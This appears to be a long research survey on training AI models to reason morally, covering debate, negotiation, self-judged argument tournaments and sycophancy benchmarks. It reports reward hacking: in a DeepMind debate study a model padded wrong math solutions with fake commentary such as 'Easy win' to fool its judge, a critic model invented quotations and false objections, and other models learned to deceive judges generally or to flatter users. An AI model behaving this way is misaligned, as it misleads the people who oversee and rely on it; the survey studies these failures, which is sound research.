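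The third step is closer to Socratic questioning than anything in *MoralReason*. It prompts the model for reasons on both sides without supplying the answer, although the model has to test those reasons itself.

Campolo tried this step on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model produced an argument that suffering is bad and flourishing good because of what these experiences are like, not because anyone says so. It also described moral intuitions as unreliable, and wrote instructions for a model to reason carefully and stay open to correction. Other models gave similar answers, including versions with their safety training removed. Campolo infers that safety training probably doesn't explain the answers, and that the models reached them by reasoning.

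The trial can't support that second inference, because all these models were trained on a great deal of moral philosophy. Claude's case against objective values included the "queerness" argument, which the philosopher J. L. Mackie made famous in 1977. Claude may have reasoned well about that material, but the trial doesn't show what a model trained without it would conclude. Nobody appears to have carried out the first two steps.

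Some evidence suggests that models need little moral teaching after their initial training. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had base models label everyday moral claims as true or false without seeing any human labels. A search program tried different labels and mostly kept those that the model could best predict from one another and that didn't contradict each other. The resulting labels matched human judgments at least 81% of the time for all four models, about as often as models fine-tuned on human labels did. The smallest Llama model had done barely better than chance when asked directly.

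This supports the version of the proposal that starts from an ordinary base model. It is not evidence about a model trained on text without ethics, because the most coherent set of labels may be the one that people's writing already contains. Such text would also be very hard to produce. Novels, court reports and advice columns are full of moral judgments, and a model trained without any of them might not learn that people mind being lied to.

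Evidence is mixed on whether other kinds of reasoning carry over to ethics. *MoReBench* found that scores on mathematics, coding and science tests failed to predict how well models reasoned about its dilemmas, which counts against the proposal. However, if Zhu and Lazar are right, those moral scores partly measure how much a model writes down. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) compares further training on coding with training on general helpfulness. Helpfulness training lowered scores on an English test of moral reasoning by 25.5 percentage points. The model trained on coding did better in English but not in Hindi. Coding may have helped or just done less damage. The models had also already trained on material about compassion for animals, so they had some grounding in ethics before the comparison began.

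Even excellent reasoning might not lead to good values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Campolo rejects this for at least some kinds of reasoner, but in the discussion under an earlier post, *free agents*, he expected only "some convergence" between such reasoners and did not know how much. A model could also conclude that suffering is bad and do nothing about it, just as many philosophy professors conclude that eating meat is wrong but still eat it. The last step of the proposal is meant to close this gap between judgment and action, but in that step people decide whether the model's suggestion is sensible. If a model concluded that wounded enemies should be killed, its developers would presumably reject the suggested change based on their own moral views.

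## Debate and negotiation between models

Debate gives the model an opponent, unlike most of the training described so far. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* for questions that people can't judge unaided. For example, someone reading a long proof may miss a mistake but recognise it once somebody points it out.

### How debate works

In the simplest version, two models, here called Alice and Bob, compete to convince a judge:

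1. Both see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and reinforcement learning makes the winner's kind of statement more likely.

Alice and Bob are normally copies of one model, so they are evenly matched. After training, the developer can use the model's opening answer and skip the debate.

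Suppose Alice and Bob are debating before a judge about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know everything about both places, because each reply narrows the dispute towards something the judge can settle.

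Irving and colleagues show how far this narrowing can go with an example about prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks her to split the total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of these counts must also be false, so Bob picks a false one and asks her to split it again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If both debaters played perfectly, a judge capable only of quick calculations could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since real judges make mistakes and real models don't play perfectly.

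Debate as a training method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model does best by telling the truth. In a small first test, two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and one had to argue for a wrong digit. The judge saw only six pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. It identified 89% of the images correctly after a debate, compared with 59% from six random pixels. But the lying program could choose misleading pixels and not fake them, whereas a debater in a moral dispute can misdescribe the case.

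Early attempts to train language models to debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about long texts and found that judges became more accurate.

### An opponent instead of a questioner

Like Socratic questioning, and unlike most other training, debate tests a model's reasons and lets a critic follow up on a weak reply. But the critic is trained to win, and a model that abandons its argument loses, whereas Socrates repeatedly invites Euthyphro to try another definition. If Alice had answered the point about the express passport service by proposing Hawaii, the judge should have declared Bob the winner. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. The models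 learn between debates instead, because training favours opening answers that survive criticism.

Some variants of debate come closer to Socratic questioning. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes debate with cross-examination, in which Bob can question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate while the judge reads the answers. The copy hasn't seen what came later, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. This is real questioning, although it is adversarial.

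Irving and colleagues also compare debate with a related method called amplification. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, one model learns to ask such questions, and another learns to answer them. The questioner learns from human examples and isn't rewarded for making the answerer fail. Irving and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead reward the questioner for exposing inconsistencies in the answers. Socrates did roughly the same when he exposed inconsistencies in Euthyphro's beliefs about the gods.

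### A critic for mathematics problems

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest test of debate training so far, and it used neither variant. It studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's errors instead of doing the task well, in reinforcement learning where a judge model supplies the reward (RLAIF). The tasks were mathematics problems like those in competitions for strong high-school students.

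In this version, one model plays both Alice and Bob and learns from both roles. Alice writes a solution, and Bob writes a short critique of it. A weaker model, which receives no training, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

For comparison, the researchers trained another copy without Bob. Its solutions improved at first, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Alice had begun filling her solutions with commentary in the voices of the judge and an imaginary Bob. 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. In one puzzle, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile that grows during the day, and the solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice wrongly assumed that the last letter to arrive would always be typed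 first after lunch, and she wrote "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win" in her solution. The judge accepted her answer of 128, although the correct answer is 704.

When Alice trained against the real Bob, this commentary didn't take over, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty. They put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

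The researchers then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Alice learned to fool this judge sooner. Bob's critiques slowed the decline in her accuracy, and letting Alice answer them slowed it further. With both, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, so a longer debate seems to help most when the judge can't solve the problem itself.

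None of this tests transfer, because the new problems were a random half of the same collection.

### Invented flaws

In most runs, Bob's instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms a correct solution. Early in training he often did so, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. In other runs, his instructions were to give the strongest evidence against Alice, and he ended up behaving the same way, so the reward affected his behavior more than the instructions did.

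Irving and colleagues tried to avoid forcing debaters to lie by letting both choose what to argue for, even if they choose the same answer. In Kenton and colleagues' version, Bob has no answer of his own and is rewarded only when the judge votes against Alice. If she is right, an honest Bob gets very little reward.

Bob usually failed to fool the normal judge. In one debate, he claimed to have found an "outcome-changing error" in a correct solution about logarithms, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. He fooled the weakened judge much more easily. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and added bold type and capitals for emphasis. When his critiques had no length limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, even with the normal judge, so the researchers capped them at 50, 100 or 150 words.

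Alice still improved, even though the judge was weak and Bob was instructed to mislead it. Perhaps Bob's false objections hurt right and wrong solutions about equally, which would leave the right ones with some advantage. This is encouraging for anyone who only wants Alice's answers, but less so for anyone who wants to teach a model to criticise well, because the model that learned to solve the problems also learned to mislead the judge.

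Rewarding Bob for honesty didn't easily fix this. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward him when the judge reached the correct verdict, and he learned slowly. He did learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that alone, so his trouble was in persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

Other research finds that debate depends on a fairly capable judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code, logic and mathematics without training the debaters. Debate worked better than a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in a variant where one player argues for a claim and another estimates how likely it is to be true. Although the game rewards honesty in theory,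 the players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave it no useful information.

### What could replace the answer key

Kenton and colleagues never used the correct answers to train Alice in the debates, so in principle a developer could run the same training on moral dilemmas. But it would be difficult to find out whether it had worked. When Alice trained without a critic, her reward rose, and only checking against the answer key revealed that she was getting worse. Theoretical work on debate also depends on correct answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines a debate's error as the distance between its outcome and the question's true answer, which nobody can calculate for a disputed moral question.

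Moral disputes are also harder to judge than mathematical ones, which can narrow to a step that the judge can check. For example, two models, Alice and Bob, might debate whether a daughter should tell her father his diagnosis after he has asked not to hear it. Alice argues that the daughter should respect his wish. Bob replies that the father is about to lend his savings to a friend for ten years. Alice answers that the daughter could persuade him to wait without telling him why. These replies are useful because each brings out a relevant fact. But the models may end up agreeing on every fact and still disagree about whether the father's wish outweighs his chance to plan his last months. The judge then has nothing left to check and must rely on its own moral views.

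Debate is also poorly suited to moral verdicts that depend on weighing several considerations at once, because it follows one line of argument down to a single point. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarise how the considerations balance and let the other attack any part of the summary. They think this works when the considerations can be added up, but aren't sure it works otherwise.

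They also doubt that debate can correct a judge who starts with a mistaken moral view, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. If so, models would learn to defend the judge's prejudices. One of their proposals is to test debate on questions where people are known to be biased and see whether longer debates reduce the bias. For example, researchers could give judges two identical job applications, one from a man and one from a woman, and check whether debate brings the ratings closer together. They would need to know only that the applicants' sex shouldn't matter, not which applicant deserves the job.

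One could also check whether the judge's opinion settles. If every new statement reverses it, the debate isn't working. But a settled opinion may still be wrong, and the judge who accepted 128 had no doubts.

Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new ones was much smaller when a judge model gave the rewards than when an answer key did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. Tricks for persuading a judge may therefore transfer more easily than the ability to solve problems. This is a problem for moral training, because a model that scores well on unfamiliar dilemmas might only have learned what impresses judges in general. Researchers need a test that a model can't pass with such tricks.

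Asking the judge to compare answers didn't help either. When the researchers showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. Tournaments in which a model ranks moral arguments may have the same problem, especially if the arguments are its own.

None of these studies trains a model by debate on moral questions and then tests it on moral questions of a different kind. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to subjects without checkable answers.

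### Negotiating over moral dilemmas

The closest experiment uses negotiation instead of debate. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,100 dilemmas. Some concern professional decisions, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, and others concern personal relationships or everyday manners. In one, your best friend is cheating on a partner who is also your close friend. They also prepared 25 pairs of opposing characters, such as one who minimises costs and another who maximises quality, or one who follows protocol and another who improvises.

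For each dilemma, the training program draws one pair of characters. Two copies of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, play them and look for a solution, and only one copy learns. Each character should pursue its own aim while taking account of the other's. The training works as follows:

1. The copies negotiate for up to seven rounds. After each round, GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed on one concrete plan, ignoring minor details.
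2. If they have agreed, the copy in training writes up the plan and justifies it.
3. GPT-4o-mini gives this answer a score from 0 to 5. If they never agree, the score is 0.
4. The program compares eight negotiations of the same dilemma and makes the model's statements in the better ones more likely.

The score measures "Collective Agency", an ideal the same research group proposed earlier. It has four parts: knowledge, benevolence, power, and vitality (the ability to adapt and keep growing). A plan scores well by expanding what people can do as well as by being kind to them.

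Scoring a failure to agree as zero has a large effect. Suppose a dilemma is negotiated eight times, and seven negotiations end in agreement and score 4 while one fails. The average score is 3.5. With the same formula as An and Du's training, the failure gets about −2.6 and each success about +0.4. The training therefore discourages everything the model said in the failed negotiation, including any good reasons it gave for refusing a bad plan.

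During training, agreement on new dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then compared the final answers of three models: the original, one trained by negotiation, and one trained on its own to score well on Collective Agency. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the first model named in each row, excluding comparisons in which its preference changed with the order of the answers.

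| | Better at resolving new conflicts | More Collective Agency, new conflicts | More Collective Agency, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiation, against the original | 63% | 62% | 63% |
| Trained alone, against the original | 42% | 58% | 69% |
| Trained by negotiation, against trained alone | 73% | 51% | 40% |

Training the model alone made it worse at resolving conflicts, while training it by negotiation made it better. The new conflicts used in the test had new pairs of characters but otherwise closely resembled the training conflicts. The open-ended questions are a better test of transfer because they involved no negotiation, and the results on them are mixed. The model trained by negotiation beat the original in 63% of comparisons when it generated words with some randomness, but in only 52% when it always generated the most likely word. It lost to the model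 trained alone, which had been trained on questions of this kind. Anantaprayoon and colleagues leave tests on substantially different value conflicts to future work.

The experiment also didn't separate the effect of negotiating from the effect of the dilemmas. The model trained alone practised on open-ended questions instead, so it might have handled conflicts better if it had trained on dilemmas too. A useful comparison would be a model trained alone on the same 1,100 dilemmas.

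### Agreeing and judging well

Anantaprayoon and colleagues concede that faster agreement may mean "premature compromise" instead of a better solution. If a colleague takes all the credit for your idea, an agreement to share the credit equally may satisfy a mediator and still be unfair. Negotiators can also agree at the expense of someone who isn't present. For example, a cost-cutter and a perfectionist might both be happy to spend more on the product and less on cleaning up the factory's waste. The benevolence part of the score may penalize some plans like this, but only if the judge model identifies who would be harmed.

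One of the published examples shows how agreement can avoid the hard part of a dilemma. A therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which another person is in prison, and the therapist must decide whether to break confidentiality. The model trained by negotiation recommends guiding the client to confess voluntarily. This serves both confidentiality and justice if the client cooperates, but the opening of the answer doesn't settle what the therapist should do if the client refuses. GPT-5.2 preferred this answer to the original model's, partly because the original overstated what it could do to free the prisoner. Yet the preferred answer also contains the claim that its approach "ensures the innocent person is exonerated".

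The negotiation somewhat resembles Socratic questioning, and more closely resembles the pupils' discussions that Berkowitz studied, because each model has to respond to what the other says. But the characters' aims stay fixed. The models look for a plan that serves both aims, and the training doesn't reward them for asking whether either aim is worth pursuing, which Socrates would probably have asked first.

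A researcher could test for this by giving one character a clearly bad goal, such as hiding a dangerous defect from customers. A model with good judgment should refuse to compromise with this character, while one that has only learned to reach agreement might offer to warn half the customers. Refusing would have scored zero in training unless the other side gave in.

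## Rewarding the better moral argument

Anantaprayoon and colleagues rewarded a model for reaching agreement on a plan. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead rewarded a model for the quality of its arguments, on the theory that learning to argue well would teach it to judge well. An obvious objection is that a good barrister can argue well for whichever side hires her. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, published by Marius De Kuthy Meurers, Aaron Parisi and Bernd Bohnet in October 2026, reports the results.

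### Dilemmas from four novels

The researchers wanted dilemmas with no easy way out. They had Gemma-4 31B, one of Google's open models, read *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* and extract 185 moral conflicts. For each one, Gemma summarised the situation, named the two values in conflict and wrote the two duties as statements in formal logic. A logic solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, then tested three things:

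- the character can fulfil the first duty;
- the character can fulfil the second duty;
- the character can't fulfil both.

In *Les Misérables*, a man steals a loaf of bread because his sister's child is starving. If he has no money and no other way to get food, he can't feed the child without stealing. If a neighbour would have given him bread, he could feed the child without stealing, so the solver would reject the case. After this check, 156 dilemmas remained.

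This check is weaker than it sounds. The solver receives only Gemma's formal version of the story, and the instructions given to Gemma suggested writing conflicting duties as direct opposites, which no situation could satisfy together. The sample answer in those instructions would itself fail the check, because it lists the theft as a fact, which makes the duty not to steal impossible to fulfil. The formal version also treats both duties as absolute, so it can't represent that a child's life matters more than a loaf.

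### A tournament with one judge

The model in training was a much smaller Gemma, with about 4 billion parameters. It both wrote the arguments and judged them:

1. The researchers pair each dilemma with five moral theories: Kant's ethics of duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics (which starts from our responsibilities to particular people) and social contract theory (which asks what rules people would agree to live under). This gives 780 prompts.
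2. The model writes eight answers to a prompt. Each must resolve the dilemma strictly within the assigned theory and recommend an action.
3. The same model compares the answers two at a time. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and it judges every pair in both orders. If its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
4. A program turns the results into a strength for each answer, much as chess ratings summarise wins, losses and draws.
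5. Reinforcement learning makes the stronger answers more likely.

The judge considers 15 aspects of an argument, grouped under logic, rhetoric and "dialectic", which covers whether the argument helps to settle the issue and deals with likely objections. Only its overall preference affects the reward. Because judges tend to favour long answers, the reward includes a penalty for length:

*strength − 0.3 × (length − average length of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight lengths*

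An answer with a strength of 1.2 that is one standard deviation longer than average would get a reward of 0.9. If the other seven rewards average 0.1, the training encourages this answer with a weight of 0.8, the difference between the two. An and Du's method would also divide the difference by the spread of the rewards, but this one doesn't.

The reward does not depend on which action an answer recommends. If two answers recommend opposite actions, the one with the better argument gets the higher reward.

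The method has little in common with Socratic questioning. The model has to give reasons, and the judge is supposed to consider objections to them, but the model never receives any objections, and none of the eight answers is a response to another.

The judge recognises good arguments reasonably well. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by some people and rated by others. When it chose the same argument regardless of the order in which the pair was shown, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the larger Gemma. But it had no stable preference on a third of the pairs, compared with only 11% for the larger Gemma. Nobody checked its judgments of the model's own moral arguments against human opinion.

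### Firmer verdicts, same sycophancy

The researchers tested the trained model on three collections very different from the training prompts. The first was the survey of moral dilemmas by Scherrer and colleagues, including the 680 ambiguous ones that An and Du also used. When the two options swapped places, the model changed its verdict in 14.3% of the ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. It also acknowledged the ambiguity slightly more often than before, so it still recognized that the dilemmas were difficult.

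The second collection comes from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged each selected poster not at fault, and GPT-4o retold each story from the other person's side. In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who has told her "you know nothing". In the retelling, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o told both women that they weren't at fault, while Gemini sided with the daughter each time. *ELEPHANT* counts a model as morally sycophantic when it clears both sides. The 11 models tested did this in 48% of pairs on average, ranging from 15% to 68%.

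*ELEPHANT* also measures whether a reply avoids giving clear guidance and whether it accepts the user's framing. One user expects a brother's business to pay for time spent looking after their sick mother. A reply that only sympathises with the user's frustration leaves that expectation unchallenged. GPT-5 pointed out that the brother owed nothing unless there was a paid leave policy.

The third collection, *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), contains 709 fables, each with five possible morals. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf tells her that getting her head back is reward enough. The right answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked", and the wrong ones include "Desperation can turn foes into allies."

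The table gives the results before training, after training, and with four sample answers in the prompt instead of training. The researchers chose these answers either to demonstrate the behaviour they wanted or at random.

| | Before training | After training | Four chosen examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
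| Indirect replies | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Clears both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable test | no comparable test |

Training made the model more decisive, but it remained about as sycophantic as before, accepted users' framing slightly more often and got about 22 more fables wrong. Decisiveness seems to have been easy to get, since even random examples reduced the model's sensitivity to the order of the options more than training did. The chosen examples also reduced sycophancy a good deal, but they made the model far more accepting of users' framing and raised the number of clear-cut dilemmas it called irresolvable from 5 to 32 out of 587.

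The model scored its own replies for indirectness and framing. The larger Gemma's scores for the same replies changed in the same directions, but they had the untrained model accepting the user's framing in 54% of replies, compared with 5% by the model's own scoring. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than any of the framing percentages.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premises to start from are those in the prompt. They haven't tested whether the two tendencies grow together during training. The training prompts may offer a simpler explanation. Each one named the competing values and told the model to work strictly within one theory, so an answer that questioned the dilemma's terms would have failed the task. No prompt came from a person with an interest in the outcome. The model got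 a lot of practice arguing from a given starting point without ever having to ask whether it was fair.

### From "because" to "must"

The model went through the training prompts twice, so the researchers could compare its earlier and later answers to the same dilemma. In its first answer to a dilemma about the death penalty, the model wrote that a being with dignity has unconditional worth *because* it is rational and can give itself the moral law. In its second, it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus" and turn to Kant's central principle. The model supported its claim with a reason in the earlier sentence, but in the later one it stated what must be done.

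This was typical. "Must" and "should" became 24% to 49% more common, depending on the theory. "Because", "although" and "even if" became less common, and sentences got shorter. "Can", "may" and "might" also increased under four of the five theories, so the researchers describe the new style as decisive but not dogmatic. The style didn't belong to any one school of ethics, and Kantian vocabulary even became rarer in the Kantian answers.

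The judge's preferences explain much of the change. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the judge tended to give higher rewards to those with more "must" and "should", and it favoured no other feature as strongly. A similar pressure arose here without the list of rewarded words that An and Du had to write.

The judge's preference may have been reasonable, because the prompt asked for a clear recommendation and "must" often introduces one. Its overall preference also followed its separate verdicts on dialectic most closely, then logic, then rhetoric, which suggests that it wasn't just rewarding eloquence. But dialectic includes dealing with objections, and the words that often introduce them, such as "although" and "even if", were disappearing. Either the model had found other ways to answer objections, or the judge was giving it credit for answering them even as it did so less often.

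Answers also grew from about 780 words to 1,078, despite the length penalty. The penalty compares each answer only with the other seven on the same prompt, so if all eight get longer together, none loses reward.

The model's new firmness didn't extend to its judging of arguments. With the human-written arguments, its preference depended on the order of the two arguments in 30% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards.

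### Changing the dilemmas and the private thinking

The model writes private reasoning before each answer, and in the main experiment the training adjusted only the answer. The researchers also trained a second copy, adjusting both the private reasoning and the answer, and a third copy on dilemmas that a model had invented.

Both copies kept nearly all the improvement in handling reordered options, but both were about four points more sycophantic than the main version. The copy trained on invented dilemmas picked up most of the new style at almost full strength, so the style came mainly from the judge's preferences, with little from Hugo or Dostoevsky. Adjusting the private reasoning weakened the style and recovered about two-thirds of the loss on the fables, but that copy accepted the user's framing nearly six points more often than the main version, despite reasoning for longer before replying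 to these posts.

All three runs produced a more decisive model that was no better at resisting the user. That agreement makes it less likely that the main result was a fluke, but the researchers ran each version only once, so the smaller differences between versions could be due to chance. They also trained only one small model, on 156 dilemmas, and a larger model with more varied practice might learn more than a style.

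### What the tests take for granted

The sycophancy test has faults of its own. Alexis Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. Counting only the faithful retellings lowered measured sycophancy by 13 points. If a retelling leaves out what the mother said, a model can reasonably clear her. The test also allows only two answers, so a model that finds neither person at fault has to clear both. These faults were present before and after training, so they can't have produced the flat result by themselves, but they could hide a small improvement.

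Accepting someone's framing isn't always a mistake either. In *ELEPHANT*, people answering general requests for advice accepted the framing 60% of the time, and the models accepted it 88% of the time.

The fables are the weakest evidence about moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call them their only test with unambiguous right answers, but Marcuzzo and colleagues had to replace at least one option in 152 of the fables, and their annotators still found some stories ambiguous. A reader can also identify a fable's moral without agreeing with it, so the model may have become slightly worse at interpreting stories rather than at moral judgment.

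The title's contrast between moral reasoning and imitation is also a little too neat. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that a model can favour both of two opposing users only by making inconsistent moral judgments. The experiment therefore improved one kind of consistency but not another. After training, the model was less influenced by which option came first, but about as influenced as before by who was telling the story. A model that ignored both could still be wrong, for example by always siding with the richer person.

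Some researchers would train directly for the missing kind of consistency. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) treats sycophancy as a failure to give the same answer when only the user's apparent preference changes. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore such cues, and sycophancy fell. But *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that methods which reliably reduced reward hacking made sycophancy worse, apparently because the models already flattered users consistently and the training reinforced that habit.

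Perfect consistency may not be the right goal. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* that a model should depart from consistency when it has a good moral or contextual reason and states it.

### Would a stronger judge help?

No version of the experiment used a fixed outside judge, so it can't show whether the problem came from self-judging or from rewarding arguments at all. The larger Gemma would have been an obvious candidate. It was much less sensitive to the order of the arguments, and on human-written arguments its overall preference agreed most often with its assessment of the logic, whereas the small judge's agreed most often with its assessment of the rhetoric. The larger model might well have rewarded a different style, but it was hardly better at picking the argument people preferred.

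The effects of training against a judge are easier to measure in mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school math problems with judges of different sizes. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained against a judge of the same size, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 78% to 99% while the model's accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the model's accuracy stayed at 61%, with no detectable improvement, even though the judge's acceptance rate rose from 66% to 78%. Rewarding the model directly for correct answers raised its accuracy by about five points.

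Judges that reason before scoring have a different weakness. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained against them earned high marks even from a stronger judge that had not been used to reward them, because the models had learned to write answers that deceived judges in general. Moral training has no answer key, so researchers could easily mistake high marks from a second judge for proof that the method had worked.

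The evidence on moral tasks is more limited. Singh trained a 27-billion-parameter model using Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores of its moral reasoning as the reward, and the model's accuracy on the ETHICS dataset fell from 78% to 66.5%. It fell just as far when Singh rewarded moral actions instead.

Giving the judge specific criteria to check may matter more than its size. The judge that Zhang and colleagues trained had only 1.7 billion parameters, but it worked from expert checklists, so it didn't need its own standard for a good moral argument. Checklists can also be wrong. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human-written checklists in *MoReBench* broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised models' scores by 18 points on average, even though the models' answers hadn't changed.

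Even an excellent judge can only choose among the answers it gets, so if all eight accept the story as given, it can't reward one that questions the story. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models ask follow-up questions when a user's assumptions look shaky, for instance by asking users who feel sure they can do a job about their qualifications. They add that doing this every time would be tiresome, and that nobody yet knows when a model should. A tournament could help answer that by including some dilemmas that leave out a fact that would change the verdict, and letting the model win by asking for it.

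## Whether a model's stated reasons match its choices

A model that learns which moral arguments its judge prefers may give reasons that have little to do with its choices. Researchers have looked for this mismatch in models that were already trained. They usually can't tell which part of the training caused it, but they can check whether the stated reasons guide the model's choices.

### Thirteen models on Kohlberg's scale

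In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including Heinz's theft and the trolley problem, in which you can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. The researchers simply asked for an answer, told the model to reason step by step, or told it to answer as a moral philosopher. A judge model then assigned each of more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's six stages, which run from avoiding punishment to following impartial principles.

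| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 made up 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for people. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged stage 5.17. The models averaged 5.61 when asked to answer as a philosopher and 5.20 when asked directly, a difference that could be due to chance.

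Kasat and colleagues' explanation, which they call "moral ventriloquism", is that developers reward answers that mention rights, dignity and the prevention of harm, so models learn to talk that way whenever they meet a dilemma. In Kohlberg's theory, people come to talk that way, if they ever do, after years of finding their earlier views inadequate. A model that had only learned the language would not have gone through any comparable process. They concede that they can't prove this explanation from the models' answers alone.

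### Why high scores prove little

High scores alone are not evidence of imitation. A panel of moral philosophers would probably also give stage 5 and 6 reasons for all six dilemmas, and nobody would conclude that they were only imitating. A model can reason well without matching the spread of stages among people. Models have no childhood and don't progress through the stages, as Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) point out in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*.

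The human figures are also rough. No people answered the dilemmas for this study, and one source for the comparison, the Moral Machine experiment, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare but didn't sort their reasons into stages. Some of the model figures conflict too. An appendix chart shows stage 4 answers from only two of the 13 models, at about 11% each, which would make the overall share less than 2%, not 10%. In one place, Kasat and colleagues report that the distance between each model's spread of stages and the human one ranges from 0.20 to 0.76, but in another they put every model above 0.60. Stages 5 and 6 dominate in every version, but the finer details aren't safe to rely on.

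The scoring is a bigger problem. Kohlberg's interviews depended on follow-up questions, which nobody asked here, and the judge put 31% of the answers at stage 6, which Kohlberg had stopped scoring. Three judge models gave similar averages, between 5.35 and 5.47, so they evidently share a standard. But all three had gone through the kind of training that supposedly teaches models to use this moral language, so they may have been scoring vocabulary rather than reasoning.

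The dilemmas are also famous. Neuman and colleagues gave several of the same ones to eight models, which readily recognised them and named the philosophical traditions involved. A model could learn stage 5 phrases about Heinz from textbooks, without any reward for moral language. That would still be imitation, but developers' rewards wouldn't be the cause.

Comparing a base model with the same model after alignment training would help separate these two sources. Kasat and colleagues instead point to a coding model, Qwen3-30B Coder, which they think received less moral feedback. It used a sparser moral vocabulary. They say it also scored lower, but it averaged 5.33, while Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of about the same size, averaged 5.00.

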